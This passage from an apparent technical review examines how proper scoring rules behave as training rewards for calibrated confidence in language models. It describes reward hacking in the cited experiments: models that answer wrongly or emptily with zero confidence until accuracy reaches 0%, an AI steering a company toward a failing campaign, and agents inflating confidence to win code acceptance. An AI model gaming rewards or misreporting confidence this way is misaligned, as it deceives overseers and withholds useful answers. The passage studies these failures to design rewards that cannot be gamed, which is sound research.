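Without the division, the rare large penalties outweigh the frequent small gains, so training correctly favors 70%. The division makes gains and penalties equal in size, so the gains outweigh the penalties by being more frequent, and training favors 90%.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the false target that training moves the reports toward when groups are large. The formula divides each outcome's probability by the spread of the scores the attempts would get under that outcome, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, the false target is 91% with the log score and 90% with Brier.

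Switching to another proper rule would not help. If all the attempts lie close to some report p, the spread of scores is proportional to 1 − p when the event happens and to p when it does not. The rule's weight function multiplies both spreads and cancels out. The odds of the false target are then the true odds times the odds the model already reports. A model that honestly reports 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, moves toward odds of 49 to 9, or 84%. Once it gets there, the target becomes 93%. The report stops moving only at 100%, or at 0% if the true probability is below one half.

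*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) reports this in training with a log reward. The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and a minimal model that could report any whole percentage from 1 to 99. With standard GRPO, the model learned to report 99% for every category with a true probability above 50% and 1% for every category below that. In the second experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell, and the researchers scored its predictions against laboratory results.

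| Training | ECE, artificial questions | AUC, artificial questions | ECE, genes | AUC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was almost the same with and without dividing by the spread, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. PPO and RLOO, two other policy gradient methods that skip this division, also produced well-calibrated models. In the gene experiment, Bereket and Leskovec evaluated standard GRPO late in training, when the other methods did best. Its validation reward had begun to fall early on, so stopping sooner might have given a smaller error.

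Ye and colleagues confirmed the effect on forecasts of real events. They trained the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air, with and without the division, to search the news and give probabilities for two or more outcomes. The table gives the resulting Brier scores on the original scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The untrained model scored 0.731.

| Training reward | Standard GRPO | Without the division |
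|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Training with the division left the model worse than it was before training. In the Brier runs, about half of the gap between the two versions came from unusable answers, which received the worst possible score. The standard version, which uses the division, gave 121 of these in 3,188 forecasts, and the version without it gave only 3. In the log runs, both versions gave similarly few unusable answers, so the gap there reflects the probabilities themselves. The reported probabilities became too extreme in these runs. Ye and colleagues show that with more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

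The division does much less harm in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. There it changes how much each question counts but not which answer is better. In forecasting, the same report can receive either of two scores, and the divisor depends on which outcome happened. The remedy is to subtract the average without dividing. Ye and colleagues prove that the expected update then has the same direction as under the original score, with its size multiplied by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of attempts.

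### The pull of the original model

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a model's outputs become less likely under the original model. This Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalty can keep the model's text from degenerating during training, but it also keeps the reports near their old values. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) left out both this penalty and the division by the spread so that the scoring rule alone would determine the incentive.

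At the optimum, the trained model gives each report with probability proportional to the original model's probability of giving it, multiplied by exp(expected score/β), where β is the size of the penalty. Suppose the original model's reports on a question form a bell curve around 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the true probability is 80%. With a Brier reward, the trained model's reports center on about 77% if β is 0.001 and about 67% if β is 0.01.

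Doubling every score doesn't change an honest forecaster's best report, but with the penalty it has the same effect as halving β, so the scale of the score now matters. Near 80%, the log score penalizes small errors about three times as heavily as Brier, so the same β has less effect on a model trained with the log score. A small penalty may do little harm. Bereket and Leskovec used a β of 0.001 in the gene experiment, and the models trained without the division were still well calibrated.

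### When the report decides what happens

People often ask for a forecast to help them choose an action. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) gives the example of a company that asks how likely each of several marketing campaigns is to reach a sales goal. The company runs only one, so it never learns how the others would have done.

Suppose campaign A has a 50% chance of success and campaign B has a 10% chance. An AI reports a chance for each, and the company runs the campaign with the higher reported chance and applies the Brier score to that report. If the AI reports both chances honestly, the company runs A, and the AI's expected penalty is 0.25. If the AI instead reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the company runs B, and the expected penalty is 0.09, so the AI gets a better score by steering the company to the campaign more likely to fail.

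Chen and Kash describe a rule by Othman and Sandholm that removes this incentive. If the company runs a campaign that the AI gave probability p, the AI receives 2p − p² for a success and −p² for a failure. This equals one point for success minus the Brier score. An honest AI expects 0.25 from campaign A and 0.01 from campaign B, so it wants the company to choose A. (A similar bonus for correct answers can discourage a model from giving deliberately wrong ones with zero confidence.)

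Even this rule can't make the AI report B's chance honestly, since any number below the report for A leads to the same choice and the same score. If the company always picks the campaign with the higher report, no rule can be strictly proper for both reports. The company can get around this by choosing partly at random, for example by running the favorite 99% of the time and the other campaign 1% of the time, and then dividing the Brier penalty by the probability of the choice it made. The AI's expected penalty is then the same as if the company ran both campaigns and scored both reports. But the company must sometimes run the worse campaign, and when it does, the penalty is multiplied by 100.

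The limits are tighter when there are more than two possible outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies an expert who recommends an action and predicts its results. It proves that a rule that never rewards a bad recommendation can strictly reward honesty only about expected utility, which is how good the results are on average for the person deciding. A company could learn its expected profit this way, but not its chance of bankruptcy. If it paid extra for accuracy about bankruptcy, the expert would gain by recommending projects whose outcome is easy to predict.

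All the rules that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose a project will be worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the company offers a few shares at every price from 0 to 1. An expert who expects a value of 0.5 buys only the shares that cost less than 0.5, which reveals the estimate. The expert's payoff is half of what Othman and Sandholm's rule would give. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that when there are several experts, the company should not let any of them bet against the project, because they could then profit from its failure.

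A forecaster may also benefit from the decision that its report influences. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyzes reports that earn both a proper score and an approval. Suppose an operator tests all the code an AI agent writes, but accepts it immediately if the agent gives it at least a 70% chance of passing. If acceptance is worth 0.04 Brier points to the agent, it will report 70% when its actual estimate is 55%, because the exaggeration raises its expected Brier penalty by only 0.15² = 0.0225.

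Lovén and Tarkoma show that a higher cutoff can restore the right decisions. With a cutoff of 90%, an agent that believes 70% loses exactly 0.2² = 0.04 in expected score by reporting 90%, and one with a lower belief would lose more than it gains from acceptance. The operator then accepts the code it wanted to accept. But every agent with a belief between 70% and 90% now reports 90%, so nobody else should treat that number as the agent's actual belief.

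### Rewards that do not match their names

Sometimes the scoring formula was never proper. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have a language model answer 50 multiple-choice questions, state its confidence in each answer and see its scores. They then put a record of this game in the prompt for new questions. Their main rule is a version of the log score, which they compare with a "symmetric linear" rule. If c is the stated confidence and k is the number of choices, the linear rule adds c − 1/k points for a correct answer and subtracts the same number for a wrong one.

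They describe this second rule as strictly proper, but it is not. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

(2p − 1)(c − 1/k).

When p is above one half, this keeps rising with c, so the best report is the highest one allowed, 99%. When p is below one half, the best report is the lowest one allowed, 1/k. Like the absolute error, the rule rewards extreme reports instead of honest ones.

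The two rules' results differed by an average of only 0.011 in ECE. Fang and colleagues conclude that their method works with any proper rule, but a comparison with an improper rule can't support that. The results were more likely similar because the scores mattered little. The record also showed the model its accuracy, its average confidence and a label such as "overconfident," and none of these depends on the scoring rule.

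In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) train diffusion language models, which write a text by revising all of it over many steps. They calculate a confidence c from how consistent the model's answer stays across the steps. The reward is one point for a correct answer plus a "spherical" term, c/√(c² + (1 − c)²). In the standard spherical score, the numerator is 1 − c when the answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues use c in both cases, so a confident wrong answer earns the same bonus as an equally confident right one. They acknowledge in an appendix that this version does not penalize overconfidence in wrong answers.

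The next table gives the expected value of each formula when the answer has a 70% chance of being right, with four choices for the linear rule. It leaves out the correctness point because that point doesn't depend on the confidence.

| Stated confidence | "Symmetric linear" | "Spherical" as printed | Real spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.100 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 70% | 0.180 | 0.919 | 0.762 |
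| 90% | 0.260 | 0.994 | 0.729 |
| 99% | 0.296 | 1.000 | 0.703 |

Only the real spherical score is highest at 70%. Wang and colleagues wanted consistent answers rather than honest probabilities, and their reward may suit that purpose. It had the best or tied-best accuracy in 11 of 24 comparisons with three other rewards. But these results are not evidence about the spherical score, or about calibration, which Wang and colleagues did not measure.

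A small change in the code can also make a proper rule improper. In their log runs, Ye and colleagues raised any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome to 0.001, but left high probabilities alone. They note that the resulting score is not proper. A forecaster who reports 0 for a rare event gets a perfect score when it does not happen and loses only about 6.9 points when it does. For a yes/no event, anyone who believes the chance is below about 0.27% therefore scores best, on average, by reporting zero. The expected gain over honest reporting is at most about 0.001 points, but the forecaster no longer has any reason to distinguish a 0.2% chance from none. Turtel and colleagues instead clip the report itself to between 0.001 and 0.999, which keeps the rule proper.

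## Experiments with supervised training

When a probability is an internal output and the outcomes are known, a developer can train it without sampling reports and comparing their rewards the way GRPO does. Learning then depends on the slope of the score, which differs greatly among the three rules.

### How strongly each rule corrects a confident mistake

A model usually computes a logit z, which can be any real number, and converts it into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives 50% and a logit of 6.9 gives 99.9%. The curve flattens at both ends. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.001 at 99.9%.

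For any smooth proper rule written as a penalty, the slope with respect to the report is w(p)(p − y), where w is the weight function. Multiplying this by p(1 − p) gives the slope with respect to the logit:

- Log loss: p − y.
- Brier: 2(p − y)p(1 − p).
- Spherical (sign reversed): (p − y)p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²)^(3/2).

The log score's weight function is 1/(p(1 − p)), which exactly cancels the flattening of the curve. The other two weight functions stay bounded, so the flattening remains. The table shows the slopes when the event does not happen.

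| Report | Log loss | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.354 |
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.162 | 0.109 |
| 99% | 0.990 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Suppose the event never happens, and each training step moves the logit by a tenth of the loss's slope with respect to the logit. Under log loss, the correction grows with the mistake. Under the Brier score, it is largest for a report of 67% and almost vanishes for a report of 99.9%. Bringing the report down from 99.9% to 50% takes about 80 steps with log loss, 5,100 with the Brier score and 10,000 with the spherical score.

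Most training programs adjust their step size to the recent size of the slopes. This partly makes up for this difference, but it doesn't change how much one example counts relative to another in the same batch. Under log loss, the slope for a mistake made at 99.9% confidence is twice as large as for one made at 50%, while under Brier it is less than a hundredth as large.

This weakness helps when the label is wrong and the model is right. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains on the sum of the log loss and the Brier loss for questions with listed options. The log loss corrects confident mistakes strongly, while the Brier loss is bounded and keeps a few mislabeled examples from dominating. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) also mixes the two. Both papers describe decision models, which give a probability for each listed option without writing any text.

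*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the small updates as a benefit in themselves, because they favor calibrated probabilities in the middle of the range. But small updates only slow learning, and a model that wrongly reports 99.9% also gets almost no correction.

In policy gradient training, the size of the reward drives the update, because the program never calculates the slope of the score. Suppose a model writes 99.9% in one attempt and 50% in another, and the event does not happen. After subtracting the average, the Brier rewards are −0.37 and +0.37, and the log rewards are −3.1 and +3.1. The log signal is about 8 times as strong as the Brier signal, compared with 500 times for the internal probability of 99.9%. A Brier reward can therefore correct a confident mistake well, provided the model sometimes writes a different probability. If it writes 99.9% in every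 attempt, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing under any rule.

### Why language models start with the log score

Developers first train a language model to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so the log score of the text is the sum of its tokens' log scores.

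The log score is also local, meaning it depends only on the probability of the text that occurred. Computing the Brier score of a whole text would also require the probability of every other text the model could have produced. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^450 possible texts of 100 tokens.

*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by scoring each token separately. The model already calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step, so the Brier and spherical scores are easy to compute. A model with the best expected score at every step also has the right probabilities for whole texts.

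Shao and colleagues trained models from scratch on two translation tasks and one summarization task. On all three, models trained with the log score learned fastest and performed best, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then Brier. Shao and colleagues suggest that the log score's larger slopes early in training may explain this. An untrained model gives each of 32,000 tokens about the same probability, so the slope for the correct token's logit is about 1 for the log score, 1/180 for the spherical score and 1/16,000 for Brier. These slopes follow the same order as the results, which supports the explanation. But Shao and colleagues also used training settings that earlier researchers had chosen for the log score, which may have put the other rules at a disadvantage.

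The Brier and spherical scores did better when a model had first been trained with the log score. Shao and colleagues switched rules for the last part of training, keeping the total number of steps the same. On English–German translation, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 27.6 to 28.0 with Brier and 28.1 with the spherical score. They also trained LLaMA-7B, an existing language model, to follow instructions. Its average BLEU score over four translation tasks was 17.6 with the log score, 20.9 with Brier and 21.0 with the spherical score.

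These gains are in text quality, not in the probabilities. Shao and colleagues found that the English–German model's log score fell considerably while its translations improved. They produced translations by searching for a highly probable text, so errors in the probabilities of unlikely words mattered little.

Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, also trained three models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on the token-level Brier score. Randomly inserting synonyms into the preceding text usually made the models' writing more similar to human text. This shows that the technique works with the Brier score, but it doesn't show that Brier is better than the log score.

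### Training a written confidence without sampling

Developers normally train a written confidence with a policy gradient method, which samples it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid sampling the confidence. The model answers a question and begins to write its confidence, and the program reads the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each possible next number i, from 0 to 100. The loss is the average Brier score over these numbers:

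q₀(y − 0)² + q₁(y − 0.01)² + … + q₁₀₀(y − 1)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is correct. Li and colleagues call this the tokenized Brier score. The program can calculate its slope exactly, as it would for any internal probability.

They prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its weight on the number closest to the true chance of being correct. If that chance is 66.7%, the model should write 67% every time. Each number has its own expected Brier score, and the loss is a weighted average of these scores, so moving weight to the best number always lowers the loss. If the true chance is 70%, a model that writes 50% half the time and 90% the other half reports 70% on average, but its expected loss is 0.04 higher than if it always wrote 70%.

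The log score would need clipping here, because a language model gives some probability to every number, including 0, and a report of 0 has an infinite log loss if the answer is correct.

Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts to answer, and tested them on that dataset and four others. The table gives the average ECE for their method and for LACIE, an earlier training method and the best of the alternatives they tested.

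| Model | Before training | LACIE | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.340 | 0.287 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.368 | 0.188 |

The improvement is large for two of the models but modest for Qwen, whose ECE on HotpotQA itself was still 0.42. The theorem describes the best possible model, which training may not reach. One possible obstacle is that the slope for each number's logit is proportional to the probability the model already gives that number, so a model that almost never writes 40% will be slow to start writing it.

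### Log loss against Brier on the same data

None of the methods compared with ConfTuner used a different proper rule in the same way, so its results don't show whether Brier was a good choice. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared log loss and Brier more directly in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning to answer HotpotQA questions correctly, with no reward for honest confidence. They then trained two classifiers, one with log loss and the other with Brier, to predict whether each of the model's answers was right. Both classifiers started from the same base model and were trained on the same answers.

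| Test | Measure | Trained with log loss | Trained with Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | ECE | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| HotpotQA | AUC | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| HotpotQA | Brier score | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Six other datasets | ECE | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Six other datasets | AUC | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Six other datasets | Brier score | 0.27 | 0.32 |

On HotpotQA, the two classifiers perform nearly equally. On the other datasets, the classifier trained with log loss is much better calibrated and has a better Brier score than the one trained with the Brier score. This can happen because properness only guarantees the best expected score on questions like those in training. The classifier trained with the Brier score still ranks the answers on the other datasets slightly better.

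*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) found a small difference in the other direction. SanSi is a decision model with 1.4 billion parameters that runs its layers eight times before answering. When trained on the sum of log loss and Brier score, it had an ECE of 0.093 on about 10,000 test questions. Without the Brier term, its ECE was 0.104 and its accuracy was almost the same (71.6% against 72.0%).

Gan and colleagues trained each version three times with different random seeds. The Brier term lowered the ECE by 0.013, 0.001 and 0.020 in the three pairs of runs. They give a 95% interval of 0.007 to 0.016 for the average improvement, but this accounts only for chance in the selection of test questions. With three runs that vary this much, the true effect could be close to zero. Averaging the probabilities from all eight passes through the layers lowered the ECE to 0.044, a much larger improvement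 than changing the loss produced.

The gap of 0.09 that Damani and colleagues found on unfamiliar datasets is several times larger than the differences between SanSi's runs, so it is less likely to be due to chance. But it comes from a single table that reports no margins of error and covers one 7-billion-parameter model. Developers who want a default have some reason to start with log loss, but there is little evidence about much larger models.

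### Rewarding correctness minus the stated probability

Sometimes a system learns only whether the option it chose was right. Antunes and colleagues give the example of a legal office that sends a court letter to one of its departments. If it chose the wrong department, the office doesn't learn which one was right, so the full label is missing.

A policy gradient method can still train honest probabilities here. The model samples an option according to its own stated probabilities and receives a reward of c − p, where c is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p is the probability the model gave it. Antunes and colleagues credit Anthony Maio's open-source project eve-rlcd with noting that this follows half the slope of the Brier score. The average update is

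Σ p(c − p)∇ln p = Σ (c − p)∇p = −½ ∇Σ (p − c)²,

where the sums run over the options and ∇ is the slope with respect to the model's parameters. The first step works because p times the slope of ln p is the slope of p itself.

For example, suppose a model gives the wrong one of two options a 90% chance. Nine times out of ten it picks that option and gets −0.9, and otherwise it picks the right one and gets +0.9. The average update lowers the wrong option's logit by 0.162 times the step size, which is exactly what the Brier slope for a 90% report would do. (The sum counts the same squared error once for each option, so half of it is the ordinary Brier score.)

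Rewarding the sampled option with 1 minus the Brier score of its own probability looks similar but fails badly. Yuan (2026) considers this reward in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*. The table shows both rewards for a question with three options.

| Option | Stated probability | 1 − Brier score | Correctness − probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 0.84 | +0.4 |
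| Wrong | 30% | 0.91 | −0.3 |
| Wrong | 10% | 0.99 | −0.1 |

The Brier reward is highest for the wrong option with the lowest probability, because a low probability is a good forecast for a wrong option. A model exploits the same loophole when it deliberately gives a wrong answer with zero confidence. In one training run, this loophole reduced accuracy on questions about the sentiment of film reviews from 63.6% to 11.1%, well below chance.

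The sound reward did about as well as direct training in SanSi. After 200 ordinary training steps, Gan and colleagues switched to the reward for the remaining 800. Accuracy was 71.7%, against 72.0% with direct training throughout, and ECE was 0.076 against 0.093, with a lower value in all three pairs of runs. But the model was overconfident on 21.6% of questions that lacked the evidence needed to answer them, against 17.5% with direct training. Direct training also used log loss plus Brier, while the reward follows Brier alone, so sampling may not be the reason for the lower ECE.

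Yuan found no advantage for the reward when the correct labels were available. The baseline was a decision model with 600 million parameters, trained on log loss and then adjusted with a single "temperature," which divides all the logits to make the probabilities less extreme. Its average ECE on four datasets with unfamiliar options was 0.121. Yuan continued its training with four methods, including this reward, that used only the outcomes of sampled options, and ran each method three times. None had a lower average ECE than the baseline before temperature adjustment, and once adjusted with its own temperature, the best one only matched the baseline.

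A developer can apply a proper score directly to the probability of the chosen option, even when only that option's outcome is known. Yuan simulated this with 5,000 customer messages to a bank. Direct training with Brier reached 93.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.025, close to the 94.6% and 0.022 with full labels. Training only on the choices that turned out to be right, which Yuan calls a common practice, gave 90.5% and 0.078 in a single run. Direct training with log loss matched the accuracy of direct training with Brier, as did using correctness minus probability as the reward.

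## Experiments that reward a correct answer and an honest confidence together

A language model that chooses its own answers can get a perfect Brier score of 0 by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting 0% confidence. If it gives an answer with a 60% chance of being right and honestly reports 60%, its expected Brier score is 0.24. The log and spherical scores have the same loophole, because the model can predict an outcome with certainty when it can guarantee that outcome.

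Damani and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to exploit the loophole during training. They took the Qwen2.5-7B model whose HotpotQA answers their classifiers had judged and trained it further with the Brier score as the only reward. The model quickly learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy fell from 63% to 0%, while its Brier score and ECE both reached 0, the best possible value.

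An evaluator who compared models by either of those numbers would rank this one first. When models choose their own answers, a fair comparison has to include accuracy, for example by subtracting the average Brier score from the accuracy. The ruined model scores 0 on that measure, while the model it started from scores 0.26.

### Why one point for a correct answer is enough

The same subtraction works as a training reward. RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), the method that Damani and colleagues propose, gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence c:

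1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right,

−c² if it is wrong.

This is the rule that Othman and Sandholm used to stop an adviser from steering a company toward a bad project. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p(2c − c²) − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (p − c)².

The second term is zero only when c = p, so the honest confidence is best for any answer. An honest model then earns p² on average, which rises with p, so it should also give the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberate error earns 0.

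One point for a correct answer is just enough to ensure that it never earns less than a wrong answer given with the same confidence. At a stated confidence of c, a right answer earns 2c more than a wrong one, which is 1.8 at 90%, 0.2 at 10% and nothing at 0%. If the Brier term counted double, the difference would be 4c − 1, so a wrong answer would earn more than a right one at any confidence below 25%.

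For other proper rules, the score for a right answer minus the score for a wrong one equals the slope of the convex curve G at the stated confidence. Choosing an answer more likely to be right therefore never lowers the expected score if G never slopes downward. The curves for the Brier and spherical scores both have a slope of −1 at zero confidence, and adding one point for correctness raises the slope by 1 everywhere. Damani and colleagues prove that some finite bonus is enough for any bounded proper rule. No finite bonus is enough for the log score, because its curve slopes downward without limit as confidence approaches zero.

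Suppose a model receives one point for a correct answer, plus the log score of its stated confidence. If its answer has probability p of being correct and it reports p, its expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.3 this is 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns ln 1 = 0, which is higher.

| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness minus twice Brier | Correctness plus log score |
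|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberate error) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A model trained with the log version does better by failing on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. With the doubled Brier term, the threshold is 50%.

### What RLCR achieved

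Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed paragraphs so that a third of the questions kept both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third kept one, and a third kept neither. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence. The researchers used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards and without a KL penalty. The table compares this model with one they trained on correctness alone.

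| Test | Measure | Correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA | ECE | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | AUC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets | Accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other datasets | ECE | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Six other datasets | AUC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The model trained on correctness alone was almost always confident, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR corrected most of this on HotpotQA while losing less than a point of accuracy, and on the other datasets it also did better than the separately trained classifiers. An ECE of 0.21 is still large, though. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, ECE on maths problems fell from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost the same accuracy (72.9% against 72.7%).

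Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Writing an analysis lowered the HotpotQA ECE of the model trained on correctness alone only to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without one. The gain also depends on the model. RLCR lowered ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B.

Damani and colleagues also tried replacing the Brier score with the log score. They first used an artificial task in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. The prompt allowed it to answer −1 with zero confidence if it was really unsure. With the Brier version, the model made real predictions and got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 0.02. With the log version, it answered −1 nearly every time, which gave it an accuracy of 0 and a perfect ECE of 0.

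On HotpotQA, however, the log version worked almost as well as Brier, with 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, and the researchers saw no sign of deliberate errors. The loophole had been easy to find in the artificial task because the prompt described it. A policy gradient method can only reinforce what the model already tries, so a model that always attempts an answer may never discover that refusing earns a higher reward.

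### Rewards that cannot be gamed

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that other models do find the loophole in ordinary datasets. They first worked out which rewards close it. By their account, Shuford and colleagues had already considered a constant bonus for a correct answer in 1966. Tan and colleagues let the bonus vary with the stated confidence.

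A smooth reward provably never favors a false confidence or a worse answer if it meets two conditions. It must be proper, meaning its weight function is never negative, and a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest possible confidence. Checking the lowest confidence is enough, because under any proper rule a higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one. If the weight function is positive everywhere, the honest confidence is the only best report. Apart from fixed bonuses, these are the same rewards that researchers have also built by averaging over users' thresholds.

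The next table lists the main rewards they tested, where c is the stated confidence.

| Reward | If right | If wrong | When deliberate errors pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | Never |
| Log alone | ln c | ln(1 − c) | Whenever the model is unsure |
| Brier alone | −(1 − c)² | −c² | Whenever the model is unsure |
| Correctness plus log | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | Below a 65% chance of being right |
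| Correctness minus twice Brier | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | Below a 50% chance of being right |
| Correctness plus scaled-down log | 1 + 0.188 ln c | 0.188 ln(1 − c) | Never, at the confidences allowed |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | Never |
| Brier–log hybrid | c | c + ln(1 − c) | Never |

The multiplier 0.188 is 1/ln 202. The models stated their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, which the researchers converted to a value from 1/202 to 201/202. Even at the lowest value, the scaled-down log reward is slightly higher for a right answer than for a wrong one.

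Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets: HotpotQA, a version of it with two sources removed at random from each question, and two collections of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K. They also trained Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K and the modified HotpotQA, and Google's Gemma 4 E2B on the modified HotpotQA. None of the runs divided rewards by the group's standard deviation. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy.

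| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Log alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
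| Correctness plus scaled-down log | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 65.4% |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Brier–log hybrid | 31.7% | 29.2% | 61.1% | 19.2% | 64.4% |

When the reward included no point for a correct answer, the model got almost everything wrong. With that point included, the full log score and the doubled Brier term reduced accuracy most on hard questions, as the theory predicts. On the modified HotpotQA, the doubled Brier term reduced the number of correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The full log score, which rewards deliberate errors over a wider range, reduced accuracy more at both levels. On DeepMath-103K, both rewards brought accuracy close to zero on easy questions as well. The scaled-down log score caused no comparable loss on any dataset. Tan and colleagues report largely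 similar results for the other two models.

By the end of training, Qwen2.5-3B sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. A developer may want this on hopeless questions, but would probably not want the model to give up whenever its chance of being right is below 65%. The problem is also easy to miss because a model can give up selectively. On BigMath, the log reward lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points on easy questions and 4.8 on hard ones, and Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy could even rise while a model gives up on some questions.

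What a model learns depends on more than the incentive. On hard BigMath questions, Qwen2.5-3B was right only about a third of the time, yet it kept attempting most of them under both gameable rewards. Damani and colleagues saw no gaming from a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the log reward on a similar modified version of HotpotQA, and suggest that the data and model size both matter. Tan and colleagues leave open when gaming occurs.

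### Choosing the direction of the error

Even when a reward can't be gamed, a trained model will misjudge its chances of being right. Tan and colleagues designed two families of rewards that penalize either overconfidence or underconfidence more lightly. Overconfidence here means stating too high a chance, even if the stated chance is below 50%. The log score doesn't consistently discourage overconfidence, because it favors reports closer to 50%, which are too high when the true chance is low.

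Both families use asymmetric rules. The weight function of "Overconfidence-k" is proportional to 1/(1 + kc), which falls as the stated confidence c rises, so the rule penalizes overstating confidence less than understating it by the same amount. The weight function of "Underconfidence-k" is proportional to 1/(1 + k(1 − c)), which rises with c, so the rule penalizes overstating confidence more. When k is close to zero, both are nearly the same as RLCR. As k grows, "Overconfidence-k" approaches a reward for correctness only, and "Underconfidence-k" approaches the Brier–log hybrid. The hybrid belongs to the beta family at (1, 0), between Brier at (1, 1) and log at (0, 0).

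The table shows the expected loss from two misreports when the true chance of being right is 50%, starting with the overconfident one.

| Reward | Loss from saying 70% | Loss from saying 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.055 | 0.038 |
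| Brier–log hybrid | 0.055 | 0.032 |

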